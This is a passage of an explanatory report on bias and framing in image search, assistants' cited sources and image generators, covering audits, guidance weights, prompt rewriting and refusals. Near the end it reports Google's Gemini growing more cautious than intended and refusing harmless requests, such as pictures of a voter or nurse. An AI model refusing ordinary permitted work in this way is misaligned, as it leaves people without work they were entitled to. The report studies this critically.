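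Position within the top ten also matters, because people look at and click on the first results far more than later ones. One way to account for this is to weight each result by one divided by its rank, so the second result counts half as much as the first and the tenth counts a tenth as much. The first of ten results then carries 34 percent of the total weight.

Search results change further down the list, though not always in the same direction. For *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021) sent the query "artificial intelligence" to six search engines on the same day in February 2020. On Google and Yandex, every image in the top ten showed AI as something human-like, such as a robot or a brain. Most of the Western engines put abstract images like schematic brains first, and images with recognisably white faces or bodies became more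 common further down. On the two non-Western engines, Yandex and Baidu, the order was reversed. Counting only the top ten images would therefore have given a different result from counting the whole page, even for the same engine.

The researchers used 200 automated browsers at once, so they could also see how much the results varied between identical searches. The 30 browsers that completed the search on Bing received 16 different images between them in their top ten results, and the 33 on Google received 11. Search engines reshuffle results partly to test which order works best, so one search is a poor guide to what other people see.

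### Audits of image search

In an audit, researchers send a system chosen queries and count what it returns. Most audits of image search have counted women and men, partly because software can label the apparent sex of thousands of faces and official statistics provide figures to compare the counts with.

In 2015 Kay and colleagues compared Google's image results for occupations with US labour statistics and found that the images exaggerated the gender imbalance in jobs seen as male or female. Metaxa and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021, adding race, and found little improvement. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) compared countries by searching for "person" in each one's main language, and found more men in the results where societies were less equal. In 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues compared image search with text search and concluded that images were especially likely to amplify gender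 bias.

Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024) applied this approach to politics in *Finding the white male*. In August 2023 they searched Google Images from 56 countries for the name of each national parliamentary chamber followed by the word "person", in the country's main language. They collected the first 75 images per query and used Amazon's image recognition software to label the people in them. Women made up about 29 percent of the people shown for both lower and upper chambers.

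The 29 percent share is well below women's half of the population but slightly above the 26.7 percent of parliamentary seats they held worldwide. Google showed significantly fewer women than actually sat in the chamber in 20 cases, significantly more in 21, and no significant difference in the other 43. It showed 5.8 percentage points too few for the US Senate and about the right share for the House of Representatives. The researchers describe women as consistently underrepresented, which is true compared with their half of the population, but the images did not generally show too few or too many women compared with the actual parliaments.

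A second audit in March 2024, which used 20 automated browsers in each of 11 countries, confirmed that women were a minority of the people shown, at 22.5 percent for lower chambers and 25 percent for upper ones. For each extra percentage point of women in a parliament, the share of women in the pictures rose by only half a percentage point.

The researchers then tested how a skewed results page affects people. They had 304 Americans and 303 Britons look for at least 20 seconds at a mock-up of the first 11 images from a Google search for their country's lower legislative chamber. One version showed equal numbers of women and men, and the other showed about one woman for every nine men. Participants estimated the share of women in the chamber before and after seeing the images.

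On average, participants who saw the male-dominated page guessed about 11 percentage points below the true figure, while those who saw the balanced page came within a tenth of a point of it. The difference between the groups is 0.93 standard deviations, about ten times the largest effect of a single photograph on opinions in Caprini's experiment. A much larger effect makes sense because participants saw a page full of pictures instead of one, and they had to estimate a number that the page seemed to illustrate directly.

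The balanced page was inaccurate, since women held well under half of the seats in both chambers. Yet people who saw it still had accurate beliefs, probably because their estimates were reasonable to begin with and seeing the page changed them little. An inaccurate page can therefore leave people's beliefs undistorted, at least on subjects they already know something about.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the harm Google does. Its skewed page had about 10 percent women, while the real pages averaged between 22 and 29 percent, so a real search would presumably shift people's estimates less. Participants also gave their estimates right after seeing the pictures, and the study did not check whether the effect lasted.

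The paper also argues that lower estimates make voters think that women are less electable and that government cares less about people like them. The link is statistically significant but small. By lowering the estimates, the male-dominated page reduced women's perceived electability by 0.17 on a scale from -5 to 5. The analysis assumes that nothing else explains why people with low estimates rate women as less electable, but the experiment did not assign those estimates at random.

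A follow-up with 781 Americans also tested the effect of race. A page that underrepresented non-white politicians lowered estimates of the non-white share of the House by about 7 points compared with a balanced page, and the page with few women again lowered estimates of women's share, by about 11 points.

#### Candidates in the Swiss election

The findings are milder for searches for individual politicians. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) searched for the names of all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections, on October 1 and again on October 17. They ran 240 automated browsers from Zurich and gathered about 1.8 million image results in the first round and 3.6 million in the second.

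Women made up 38.7 percent of the people in the pictures in the first round and 39.1 percent in the second, against 42.5 percent of the candidates on the ballot lists. The gap is statistically significant but only three or four points. It came from searches for men, which returned noticeably more men than women. Searches for women returned as many men as women on average, because candidates often appear with colleagues.

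The researchers also measured facial expressions, which are closer to framing than a headcount. Women smiled in 65.3 percent of images and men in 60.9 percent. The difference was 5.4 percentage points after adjusting for party, experience and position on the list. Pictures of women showed slightly more happiness and calm and slightly less anger, fear, sadness and disgust, by one or two percentage points. The contrast was strongest in conservative parties, and most cantons showed no difference.

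It is hard to tell whether the smiles come from Google's ranking or from the pictures available to it. Many pictures of minor candidates come from their own campaigns, so Google may be passing on how parties and candidates present themselves. To find out, researchers would need to know all the pictures Google could have shown for each name. If women smile in 65 percent of those as well, the ranking is not raising the share of smiling pictures.

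Candidates whose pictures showed more smiles and stronger emotions, positive or negative, also won more votes. Adding the image measures to a model that already included party, incumbency and news coverage explained another 2.5 to 3.1 percent of the variation in votes. But a professional campaign probably brings a candidate both better portraits and more voters, so this does not show that the pictures won any votes. The share of women in the pictures did not predict votes.

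#### Victims of the Holocaust

The audit that comes closest to measuring a visual frame examined how Google Images depicts Holocaust victims. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova searched for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 locations, in each location's official languages, and collected 4,381 results. They separated pictures that show people in the setting of the atrocity, such as imprisoned, under arrest or dead, from pictures that show them outside it, such as before the war or as survivors. A vision-language model sorted the pictures, and its labels agreed well with an expert's.

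The researchers had expected Google's image results to be similar to what museums and memorials show, which has moved towards victims' whole lives and often gives prominence to women and children. Instead, about 76 percent of the images had the atrocity setting, and only about 40 percent of the people shown were women and about 14 percent were minors.

The results varied greatly between places. For Italian queries from Italy, nearly all images showed the atrocity, compared with fewer than half for Serbian and Hebrew queries. Every image for Hebrew queries from Israel included a person, but in Sweden and Croatia fewer than 60 percent did, and the rest showed things such as memorial sites. The researchers tried to explain the variation by the number of memorials in a country, the number of victims who came from it and its current level of gender equality. Only the number of victims mattered,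 and countries that had lost more people unexpectedly had fewer images with people in them.

Makhortykh and colleagues did not check whether the people in the images were victims, so some may be guards, or politicians at a ceremony. They also collected the results by hand instead of running many searches at once, so some of the variation between countries may come from Google's routine reordering of results, though that alone is unlikely to explain differences as wide as the one between Italy and Serbia. An Italian and a Serbian pupil searching for the same school project would get quite different ideas of who the victims were, and neither would have a reason to suspect that the other's results were different.

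### Pictures beside an assistant's answer

No published audit appears to have measured the photographs that assistants attach to political answers. The feature is recent, and researchers have concentrated on the text of answers and the sources they cite. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) deals with video. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checked the citations of four AI search engines on US politics and health for signs that the sources were AI-generated.

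Technical obstacles also make it hard to collect data from search systems. AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich collected AI summaries from Google and Bing before Switzerland's June 2026 vote on capping the population at 10 million. Hertweck reports in *Restricted (Over)view* that Bing returned summaries for about 80 percent of queries at first but for almost none within days, possibly because Microsoft had detected the automated searches. Google kept changing its page layout, which broke the software that extracted the sources. The team could repair the data because it had saved every results page in full.

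Source audits are still useful for studying image selection, because an assistant that takes a picture from the web takes it from a page. They show that different assistants use different pages, that a few pages supply much of the material, and that the assistant itself decides what to search for.

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five AI models the same question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10 percent of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Over half of Claude's citations were to news, and Claude almost never cited campaign or government sites.

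If the pictures came from the cited pages, the choice of sources would strongly affect how candidates are portrayed. A campaign site supplies the portrait the candidate likes best, while a news site may show the candidate mid-argument. GPT would then tend to show flattering pictures of anyone with a good website, and Claude would tend to show pictures that match the tone of the news coverage, though neither tendency is obviously fairer.

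The models also wrote different search queries for the same question. Claude looked for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini did roughly the reverse. A search for a candidate's polls returns different pages, and probably different photographs, than a search for the candidate's health policy. Unlike an ordinary image search engine, the assistant chooses the search terms as well as the results.

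A few editors could have a lot of influence over the images people see, because citations are concentrated on a small number of pages. More than half of the 940,000 citations that Hertweck's team collected went to 78 links. If an assistant picked its pictures from the same pages, most people who asked about a national referendum would see preview images from a few dozen articles.

Source audits suggest a mild left lean in the United States. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. About 9 percent went to news outlets, and those leaned left, judging by which voters shared them on Twitter. In 1,534 comparisons of two answers, the political leaning of the cited news was not detectably related to which answer users preferred, so a company that relied on user ratings would have little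 reason to correct a tilt.

Left-leaning citations don't show that the pictures lean left as well. Most citations are not to news, and an outlet that leans left overall may illustrate a given story with a neutral agency photograph. In Gasparyan and Sirotkina's study of migrant caravans, the pictures at centrist outlets had no particular slant. It is also unclear whether assistants take their pictures from the pages they cite. If they send a separate query to an image index instead, the audits of image search are the better guide, and those found tilts that varied by subject and place.

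Whichever route an assistant takes, it shows fewer pictures than an image search does. In the worked example, going from ten pictures to one raises the average share of frame A only from 83 to 86 percent. The larger change is the loss of the one or two frame B pictures that the ten would usually have included.

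## How image generators fill in what a request leaves open

An image generator has to supply every detail that a request leaves out, including the camera position, whereas a search engine that returns a photograph of a march shows what the photographer captured. A human illustrator could ask the client what they had in mind, but most generators produce an image without asking.

Adding detail to a request settles some features of the image but leaves others to the generator. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, tested requests that name both a sex and a job, such as a photograph of a woman working as a firefighter. They generated each image twice from the same starting noise, changing only "man" to "woman", so any difference between the two came from that word. Across 20 occupations and four openly available generators, the men were more often doing the job and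 looking down at their work, while the women were more often idle, posing, or framed as in a portrait. The women also looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, by between 1.8 and 9.1 years on average, though no request mentioned age.

Counting the men and women in the images would not reveal the slant, because nearly every request for a woman produced an image of one. The slant is in how the pictures present people, with one showing a person fighting a fire and the other a person dressed for it. The gap in posture also depended on the job, since both the men and the women posed when the researchers left the occupation out.

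*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) describes an experimental interface that, unlike ordinary products, shows users several interpretations of a request and requires them to pick one before it generates an image.

### Where the defaults come from

Most of the captioned pictures in a generator's training data come from the web, and people who write captions rarely mention what they take for granted. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) examined samples from LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and found that the pictures for "nurse" included dolls and sexualised costumes. A model trained on them learns to associate the word with both hospital staff and fancy dress.

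*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on bias in generators and traces that bias through three parts of a typical model. A text encoder turns the request into numbers. If it places "doctor" close to words for men, the encoded request is biased towards a man before any drawing starts. The main network, which has learned what pictures with such captions look like, then makes the image in a compressed form, and a decoder expands it to full size. Smith and colleagues argue that compression can lose details that were rare in the training pictures, such as some skin tones or cultural objects. The decoder can't restore details lost this way.

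The main network commonly takes 20 to 50 steps to turn the starting noise into a picture. It arranges the scene first and adds fine detail later, and this order matters for framing. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the unfinished pictures of men and women at each step. The difference in layout reached about 80 percent of its final size within the first 10 to 20 percent of the steps.

The researchers then used the request for a man in the early steps and the request for a woman in the rest. The final picture kept 57 to 81 percent of the layout for the man. In three of the four generators, a woman appeared in only 50 to 81 percent of the pictures, because the early steps had often fixed the person's sex as well.

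The researchers therefore averaged the predictions for a man and a woman during the early steps, then followed the actual request. This removed 79 to 97 percent of the gap on their overall score for posture, activity, gaze and objects, and kept the requested sex in at least 95 percent of pictures. The gap in expression and clothing, which form later, fell by only 13 to 28 percent. Adding an instruction to the request worked much less well, removing 14 to 18 percent of the part of the posture gap that came from naming a job.

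Camera position and the arrangement of a crowd are also part of the layout, so the first few steps probably determine whether a generated protest is shown from the roof or from the side street. However, Chakraborty and colleagues tested only images of people at work.

### Guidance and the loss of variety

Left to itself, a generator often follows the request loosely. Most diffusion models, as generators that work from noise in this way are called, correct this with a technique named classifier-free guidance, which *Generative Models* (2026) traces to a 2022 paper by Ho and Salimans. During training, developers blank out some of the captions, so that the same network learns to predict both with and without a prompt. When it draws, it makes both predictions at each step and combines them:

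guided prediction = v(no prompt) + w × [v(prompt) − v(no prompt)]

Here v is the network's prediction, w is the guidance weight, and the part in square brackets is the difference the prompt makes. At w = 0 the request has no effect, and at w = 1 the model uses its ordinary prediction for that request. Above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt changes.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that guidance approximately samples from a sharpened distribution, which concentrates on the commonest kinds of picture and suppresses the rarer ones. With the formula above, the probability of a picture x becomes proportional to

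p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w

where p(x) is how common the picture is overall and p(prompt | x) is how likely it is to go with that prompt. Raising the second term to a power turns a modest advantage into a large one.

Suppose a model draws either disorder or a peaceful crowd for the prompt "a protest", and draws disorder 60 percent of the time when the guidance scale w is 1, which adds no exaggeration. If both kinds are equally common among pictures in general, a picture of disorder is 1.5 times as likely to go with the prompt as a picture of a peaceful crowd. At w = 3, the odds of disorder become 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, so about 77 percent of the pictures show disorder.

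The result can be lopsided even if the model starts out balanced. Peaceful crowds appear in pictures of concerts, parades and football matches, so suppose they are three times as common overall as scenes of disorder. If the model draws each half the time at w = 1, disorder must be three times as distinctive of the word "protest". Guidance raises that factor of three to the power of the weight, so at a weight of 2 it becomes nine:

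| Guidance weight | Share showing disorder, if both kinds are equally common overall | Share showing disorder, if peaceful crowds are three times as common overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 75% |
| 3 | 77% | 90% |
| 5 | 88% | 99% |

Guidance therefore favours images that are hard to mistake for anything else, and these are often clichés. Similarity scores in image search tend to favour them for the same reason.

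These figures are idealised because real samplers follow the sharpened distribution only roughly, but experiments also show variety falling as the weight rises. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two standard measures of variety dropped. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) measured the share of women in pictures of occupations at five weights. In FLUX.2, a recent open model, changing the weight alone shifted that share by 15.9 percentage points. Most of the shift came at low weights, as in the table. Some occupations were extremely skewed even at the recommended weights of 3 to 5.

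Engineers raise the weight to make pictures match requests better, but this also narrows the range of pictures. Few users see the setting. It complicates research too, because findings about a model depend partly on the weight the researchers chose. Ding and colleagues, for instance, used a weight of 8.

### Tuning to human preferences

After the main training, many developers tune a generator towards pictures that people like. They collect people's choices between pairs of images, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the generator to earn higher scores from the reward model. Developers also use reward models to filter outputs and compare generators.

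Reward model scores reflect preferences that have little to do with the request. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that four reward models trained on human preferences gave higher scores to attractive faces. CLIP, which developers had used to build many such models, did not show this pattern, which suggests that it came from the preference data. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimised images to score well on two reward models, HPS and ImageReward. The people in the images were diverse at the start but converged on white subjects.

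Stereotypes may enter in the same way. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, interviewed 17 people about pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. Participants said they valued inclusivity but often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they expected. If people who compare pictures for a company react the same way, tuning a generator on their choices would reward the familiar view of a subject. Seventeen interviews can't establish that, and none of these experiments tested political subjects.

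### Reproducing a skew and amplifying it

An image generator reproduces a skew in its training pictures if it returns the same mix, and amplifies the skew if it returns a more lopsided one. Smith and colleagues give an example of amplification from a 2024 study by Seshadri and others, in which about 25 percent of the people in the training pictures for "engineer" were women, but only about 10 percent of those in the generated pictures were.

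Guidance alone could produce a shift of that size. A 25 percent share means odds of one woman to three men. If pictures of women and men are equally common overall, raising the guidance weight from 1 to 2 squares those odds to one to nine, or a 10 percent share. This calculation doesn't establish that guidance was the cause.

The comparison also depends on which training pictures are counted. Captions may say "female engineer" more often than "male engineer", because writers tend to mention what they find unusual. In that case, fewer than 25 percent of the people in pictures captioned just "engineer" would be women, and some of the apparent amplification would come from the generator reproducing the proportions in that narrower set.

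Generated images can be compared with real-world statistics as well as with the training data. Smith and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi, which compared generated pictures of 43 occupations with US workforce statistics and found only eight within a 5 percent band of the real figures. A generator can reproduce its training data faithfully and still misrepresent the workforce, while amplifying a skew in the data could in principle bring its images closer to the real figures by accident.

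### What is known about the newest commercial generators

Most of this account comes from open models, whose workings researchers can inspect. Google and OpenAI do not publish the training pictures, guidance settings or preference data behind their current generators, which may also use a different basic method. When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, it described the system as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The findings about early denoising steps may not apply to such a system. Companies may also rewrite a request before the model receives it, which makes it harder to tell where a skew came from.

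In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used four neutral prompts to generate 3,200 photorealistic images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. More than 96 percent of the people in the images looked white. Gemini mostly drew people who looked female, while GPT mostly drew people who looked male.

In the most recent broad test, *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) made about 2,400 images with six newer models, including GPT-Image-2 and two Gemini image models. Their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each described two people and left open which of them had some trait or caused some problem. One prompt involved a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom fails to help at an event. They asked for each scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. They labelled each result as biased if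 it gave the trait or blame to the person the stereotype suggests, counter-biased if it gave it to the other person, and neutral if it left this open.

Of the photos generated by the four commercial models, 25.9 percent were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics, which brought the share for comics to about 44 percent. Across all formats, Korean prompts produced biased results 7.2 percentage points more often than English ones.

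For English prompts, GPT-Image-2's comics were more often biased than its photos, but also more often counter-biased. Of its photos, 68 percent were neutral, 18 percent were biased and about 15 percent were counter-biased. Only 16 percent of its comics were neutral, while 40 percent were biased and 43 percent were counter-biased. A comic has to show who did what, so it can rarely leave the question open. Averaged over the four commercial models, 42 percent of the English comics were biased and 41 percent were counter-biased. The Korean comics leaned towards the stereotype, with 46 percent biased and 34 percent counter-biased.

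The comics also added unrequested explanations. When the truck driver failed to help, the pictures showed confusion or incompetence, but when the optometrist failed, they showed a heavy workload. They assigned different causes to the same failure, and assigning causes is one function of a frame in Entman's definition. The counts of biased and neutral pictures do not capture this because they record only who failed.

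The two open models, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, produced neutral pictures 93.6 percent of the time. Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' failure to follow the prompts. A low bias score can therefore mean that a generator left out the detail being tested.

#### Are generators getting less biased?

*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) compares 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024, using 300 pictures of 100 random objects from each. General-purpose models became less biased over that period, but models that other developers had adapted for particular art styles were markedly more biased.

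This study uses "bias" in an unusual sense, for a score that combines how far a few unrequested objects dominate the pictures, how much the objects in each picture differ from those in the prompt, and how often a classifier fails to recognise the requested object. A model that draws an apple hanging from a tree when asked for an apple scores worse, because the prompt didn't mention a tree. The score measures how a model fills gaps, but the study's prompts covered only objects, not people or events, so a model could improve its score and still draw every protest as a riot.

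Larger studies of how image generators depict people suggest the problem persists. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday situations through five leading models and analysed about 2.3 million images. Women appeared mostly in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. Women were also underrepresented in financial activities.

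An audit of one image generator is a poor guide to which subjects another generator slants most. In the test of men and women at work, the four generators shared the same stereotypes, but the occupations with the largest gaps differed between generators. The rank correlation between any two was between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order.

### Tests on political subjects

Nearly all this evidence concerns gender, race, age and occupation, and very little concerns political frames. Park and colleagues left out the political orientation category of the dataset they adapted, along with four others that were hard to show visually or existed in only one language. *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025), which deals with news images, notes that most methods for finding bias in images have not been applied to politics. No published study appears to have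 measured how often generators depict protests as violent. The existing tests cover war, migrants, political labels and politicians, and most of them used models that are now old.

#### War

Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025), in *Generic visuality of war?*, come closest to testing framing. In March 2024 they asked the American generator Midjourney and Kandinsky, made by the Russian state-owned bank Sber, for professional photos of 41 Ukrainian cities. Each request described the city as under attack, occupied or liberated, by either Russia or NATO, for 246 combinations in all. Some of these events never happened, since NATO has not attacked Ukraine. Midjourney answered every request, while Kandinsky blocked about half.

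Ruins were the most common element in both Midjourney's and Kandinsky's pictures, and made up more than 70 percent of the elements the researchers counted in Kandinsky's. People were rare, and the dead or wounded were almost absent, so the pictures showed damage but seldom who suffered or caused it. Most showed the scene from above, as a drone would, though over 30 percent of Midjourney's were at street level.

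One word in the request could change the frame. Asked for a city under Russian attack, Midjourney drew combat. Asked for a city under Russian occupation, it mostly drew attractive, intact places with Orthodox churches, even for cities that Russian forces had destroyed, such as Mariupol and Popasna. Someone who saw only those pictures could conclude that occupation had brought calm. Requests involving NATO produced more tanks and other military machines.

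Makhortykh and Bareikytė caution that they can't generalise from these patterns, because a generator's output varies at random. Both models have also changed since March 2024.

#### Migrants

Ding and colleagues used SDXL, an open model released in 2023, to generate many portraits for each of 40 short prompts, then merged each set into one composite face. The prompts included "an immigrant", "a refugee", "a deportee" and "a welfare recipient". Composites for marginalised groups, including these four groups, had significantly darker skin than the others, as did those for criminals. White-collar composites had lighter skin.

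The composites show a typical face but not the spread around it. Only six of the 40 composites looked like women, but the share of women in the pictures may differ from 15 percent, because a set with 60 men and 40 women could still produce a male-looking composite. The method also removes the setting, such as whether the refugee stands in a camp or a classroom.

*Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (2024) asked ChatGPT to imagine and draw a refugee family new to Canada ten times, and an immigrant family ten times. It concluded that the system overgeneralised refugees' backgrounds. Ten attempts per group are enough to notice a strong default but not to estimate its size.

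#### Political labels

Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 for photos of a "democratic", "republican", "communist", "fascist" or "terrorist" person, among others, and generated more than 50 images per topic. Men were the majority for every label except "democratic" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both models depicted more than 90 percent of "terrorists" as Middle Eastern. Up to half of the people in the "terrorist" and "communist" pictures were overweight, compared with none for "democratic".

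This is evidence that a political label can lead an image generator to add unflattering physical traits. But the labels are ambiguous, since "a democratic person" could mean a supporter of the US Democratic Party or someone who believes in democracy. People also judged weight and race by eye, using a few broad categories.

#### Politicians

Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes an experiment that AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, ran before the 2024 European elections. The group put the names of German candidates from the main democratic parties into four neutral requests in English and German, such as one for the candidate giving a speech to a crowd. DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion XL produced 8,700 pictures.

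The pictures seldom resembled the candidates. The women were young, white and thin, and the men were often in their fifties, with large chins and beards. Many pictures included US flags or American scenery, although the candidates were German. Sometimes a candidate's name alone was enough to add a Turkish or Armenian flag or a headscarf, and some names produced pictures of angry people who seemed close to violence, which Kayser-Bril reads as possible evidence of anti-Muslim bias.

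AlgorithmWatch did not count any of this because it considered judging age, gender and race from pictures unreliable. It published the images for people to browse instead, so the experiment documents kinds of slant but not how common they are. Kayser-Bril also asked the companies about their safeguards. Midjourney and OpenAI did not reply. An adviser to Stability AI said the company had put in place "a number of mitigations" but did not name any.

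## How hidden rewriting and refusals change the image

In most commercial image generators, a language model first expands, translates or edits the user's request, a step known as prompt revision, and a policy filter may block the request. The user usually sees only the picture, or a message that the system cannot make one.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that people typically cannot turn off the rewriting. Companies show the rewritten text only through their programming interfaces (APIs), not on their websites. Around March 2026, xAI, which makes Grok, stopped providing it even there.

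### One request, before and after

In January 2025, the researchers asked DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator, for "an opposition politician in Australia". OpenAI's software expanded the prompt from five words to 52. The new text described a politician "with neutral features", neatly combed hair, a dark suit and a conservative tie. It also described the Sydney Opera House behind the politician under a blue sky, and a koala on a eucalyptus tree in the foreground.

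The rewritten prompt dropped "opposition", the only word about the politician's role. It could have described a speech in parliament or a rally against the government, since opposition is hard to show in a portrait. Someone who saw only the image would probably blame the image generator for the koala, although it came from the rewritten prompt.

### The WORLDVIEW study

The Australian politician example comes from WORLDVIEW, a set of requests that Urman and colleagues wrote to test whether the rewriting itself is slanted. They began with 280 short English requests, 20 in each of 14 subject areas, including housing, religion, politics, policing and immigration. They sent each one without naming a place, and then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 requests in 15 languages. Besides DALL-E 3, they tested Google's Imagen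 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

Their first measure is how much naming a place changes the rewritten text. They turned each rewritten text into a vector and calculated

markedness = 1 − cos(rewrite with no place named, rewrite with the place named)

A score near 0 means naming the place made little difference. The United States scored lowest on all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, and the United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35. Requests in Finnish about Finland scored highest, reaching 0.47 on DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. A user who names no country therefore gets a description close to the one for the United States.

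A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Morocco should differ from one in Ohio. For most of the places, the language also changed, so the score mixes the effects of place and language.

The second measure, flattening, shows whether the rewriting adds the same few words whatever the subject. For each place, the researchers found the ten added words most distinctive of it and counted how many rewritten requests contained at least one of them. For Swiss and Nordic places, 77 to 96 percent did, with words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet". On all three systems, "pyramid" was among the top words for Egypt and "suburban" was among the top words for the United States. When the researchers asked DALL-E 3 for a person doing sports in Egypt, the rewritten text described a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background.

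The flattening score is the average of that share and the proportion of all added words that were distinctive of the place, so a high value on one can offset a low value on the other. The Swiss and Nordic places top the ranking almost entirely because a few words kept recurring, since only 15 to 22 percent of their added vocabulary was distinctive. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which places the rewriting treats worst.

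#### Does the rewriting cause the stereotypes?

The added words would matter less if image generators drew the same clichés without them, so the researchers tested this. They gave the original and rewritten versions of the requests about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to two open generators that do no rewriting, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They kept all the settings the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures came from the rewriting. A vision-language model then described each picture, and the researchers counted words in the descriptions.

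| Word in the description | Place | FLUX.2, original request | FLUX.2, rewritten | SDXL, original request | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack", as in Union Jack | UK | 12% | 40% | 2% | 18% |
| "Decker", as in double-decker | UK | 6% | 16% | 1% | 13% |
| "Desert" | Australia | 0% | 14% | 2% | 10% |

India was a partial exception. The generators drew bindis and dhotis when given the original requests, and the rewriting added marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal.

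This is good evidence that rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, though it comes from only four English-speaking contexts. To save money, the researchers also used one small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, for the rewrites, and ChatGPT may use a different one. A smaller test on Switzerland that separated the effect of rewriting from that of language supported the same conclusion. In the commercial systems, between 33 and 46 percent of the words most distinctive of a place in the picture descriptions were already distinctive in the rewritten text. The rest presumably came from the image generators.

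The scores pool all 14 subject areas, so they do not show whether rewriting favours a particular visual frame in politics, such as disorder at a protest.

### Gemini's historical pictures

A company can also use rewriting to correct a skew. When Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for "a family", the rewritten text described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black adolescent girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. OpenAI was probably trying to avoid drawing a white family every time, but the rewrite puts all the variety into one picture and describes a family unlike almost any real one. The system could instead choose one kind of family at random for each request. The pictures would then vary across users, though each request would still show only one kind of family.

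In February 2024 a correction of this kind caused much worse trouble for Google, whose chatbot Gemini had begun making pictures of people about three weeks earlier. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, American Founding Fathers and US senators from the 1800s, and conservatives attacked the technology industry's "woke" agenda.

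Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account on February 23 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He explains that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted people who asked for football players, or a person walking a dog, to get a range of people. Raghavan says two things went wrong. The tuning did not allow for requests that should clearly not show a range, and over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

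The first failure comes from applying the same correction to requests that need different reference distributions. Suppose a generator draws a white man 90 percent of the time when asked for a doctor, and tuning cuts this to 40 percent. That probably brings the pictures closer to the people who work as doctors. The same tuning makes pictures of US senators in the 1800s less accurate, because those senators were all men and nearly all white. The mistake is also more serious for historical requests, because a drawing of real people such as the Founding Fathers can be false, not just unrepresentative as a drawing of an imaginary doctor can be.

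Raghavan writes that when a request names a type of person or a historical setting, Gemini should follow it exactly. That rule covers a request for senators of the 1800s, but not a request for "a US senator" today, where the generator could reasonably match the makeup of either the current Senate or the population.

Google stopped generating images of people and promised extensive testing before it resumed. It also advised people to use Google Search for news and current events. Raghavan does not say whether the "tuning" changed the model, added words to users' requests, or did both, so the episode is weaker evidence about rewriting than the WORLDVIEW experiment.

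### Refusals as selection

While Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people, Gemini would not draw a voter, a nurse or a crowd of protesters. A refusal produces no picture to inspect, but it still affects which pictures exist. If a generator will depict some people or causes but not others, the pictures people can make with it are skewed, even if each one matches its request.

Suppose users ask for 1,000 pictures of each of two candidates, half flattering and half unflattering. The filter allows all the flattering requests, but it refuses 20 percent of the unflattering requests about the first candidate and 80 percent of those about the second. The first candidate ends up with 500 flattering and 400 unflattering pictures, and the second with 500 and 100. Unflattering pictures make up 44 percent of the first set and 17 percent of the second. In practice the gap would be smaller,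 because some users would reword the request or use another generator.

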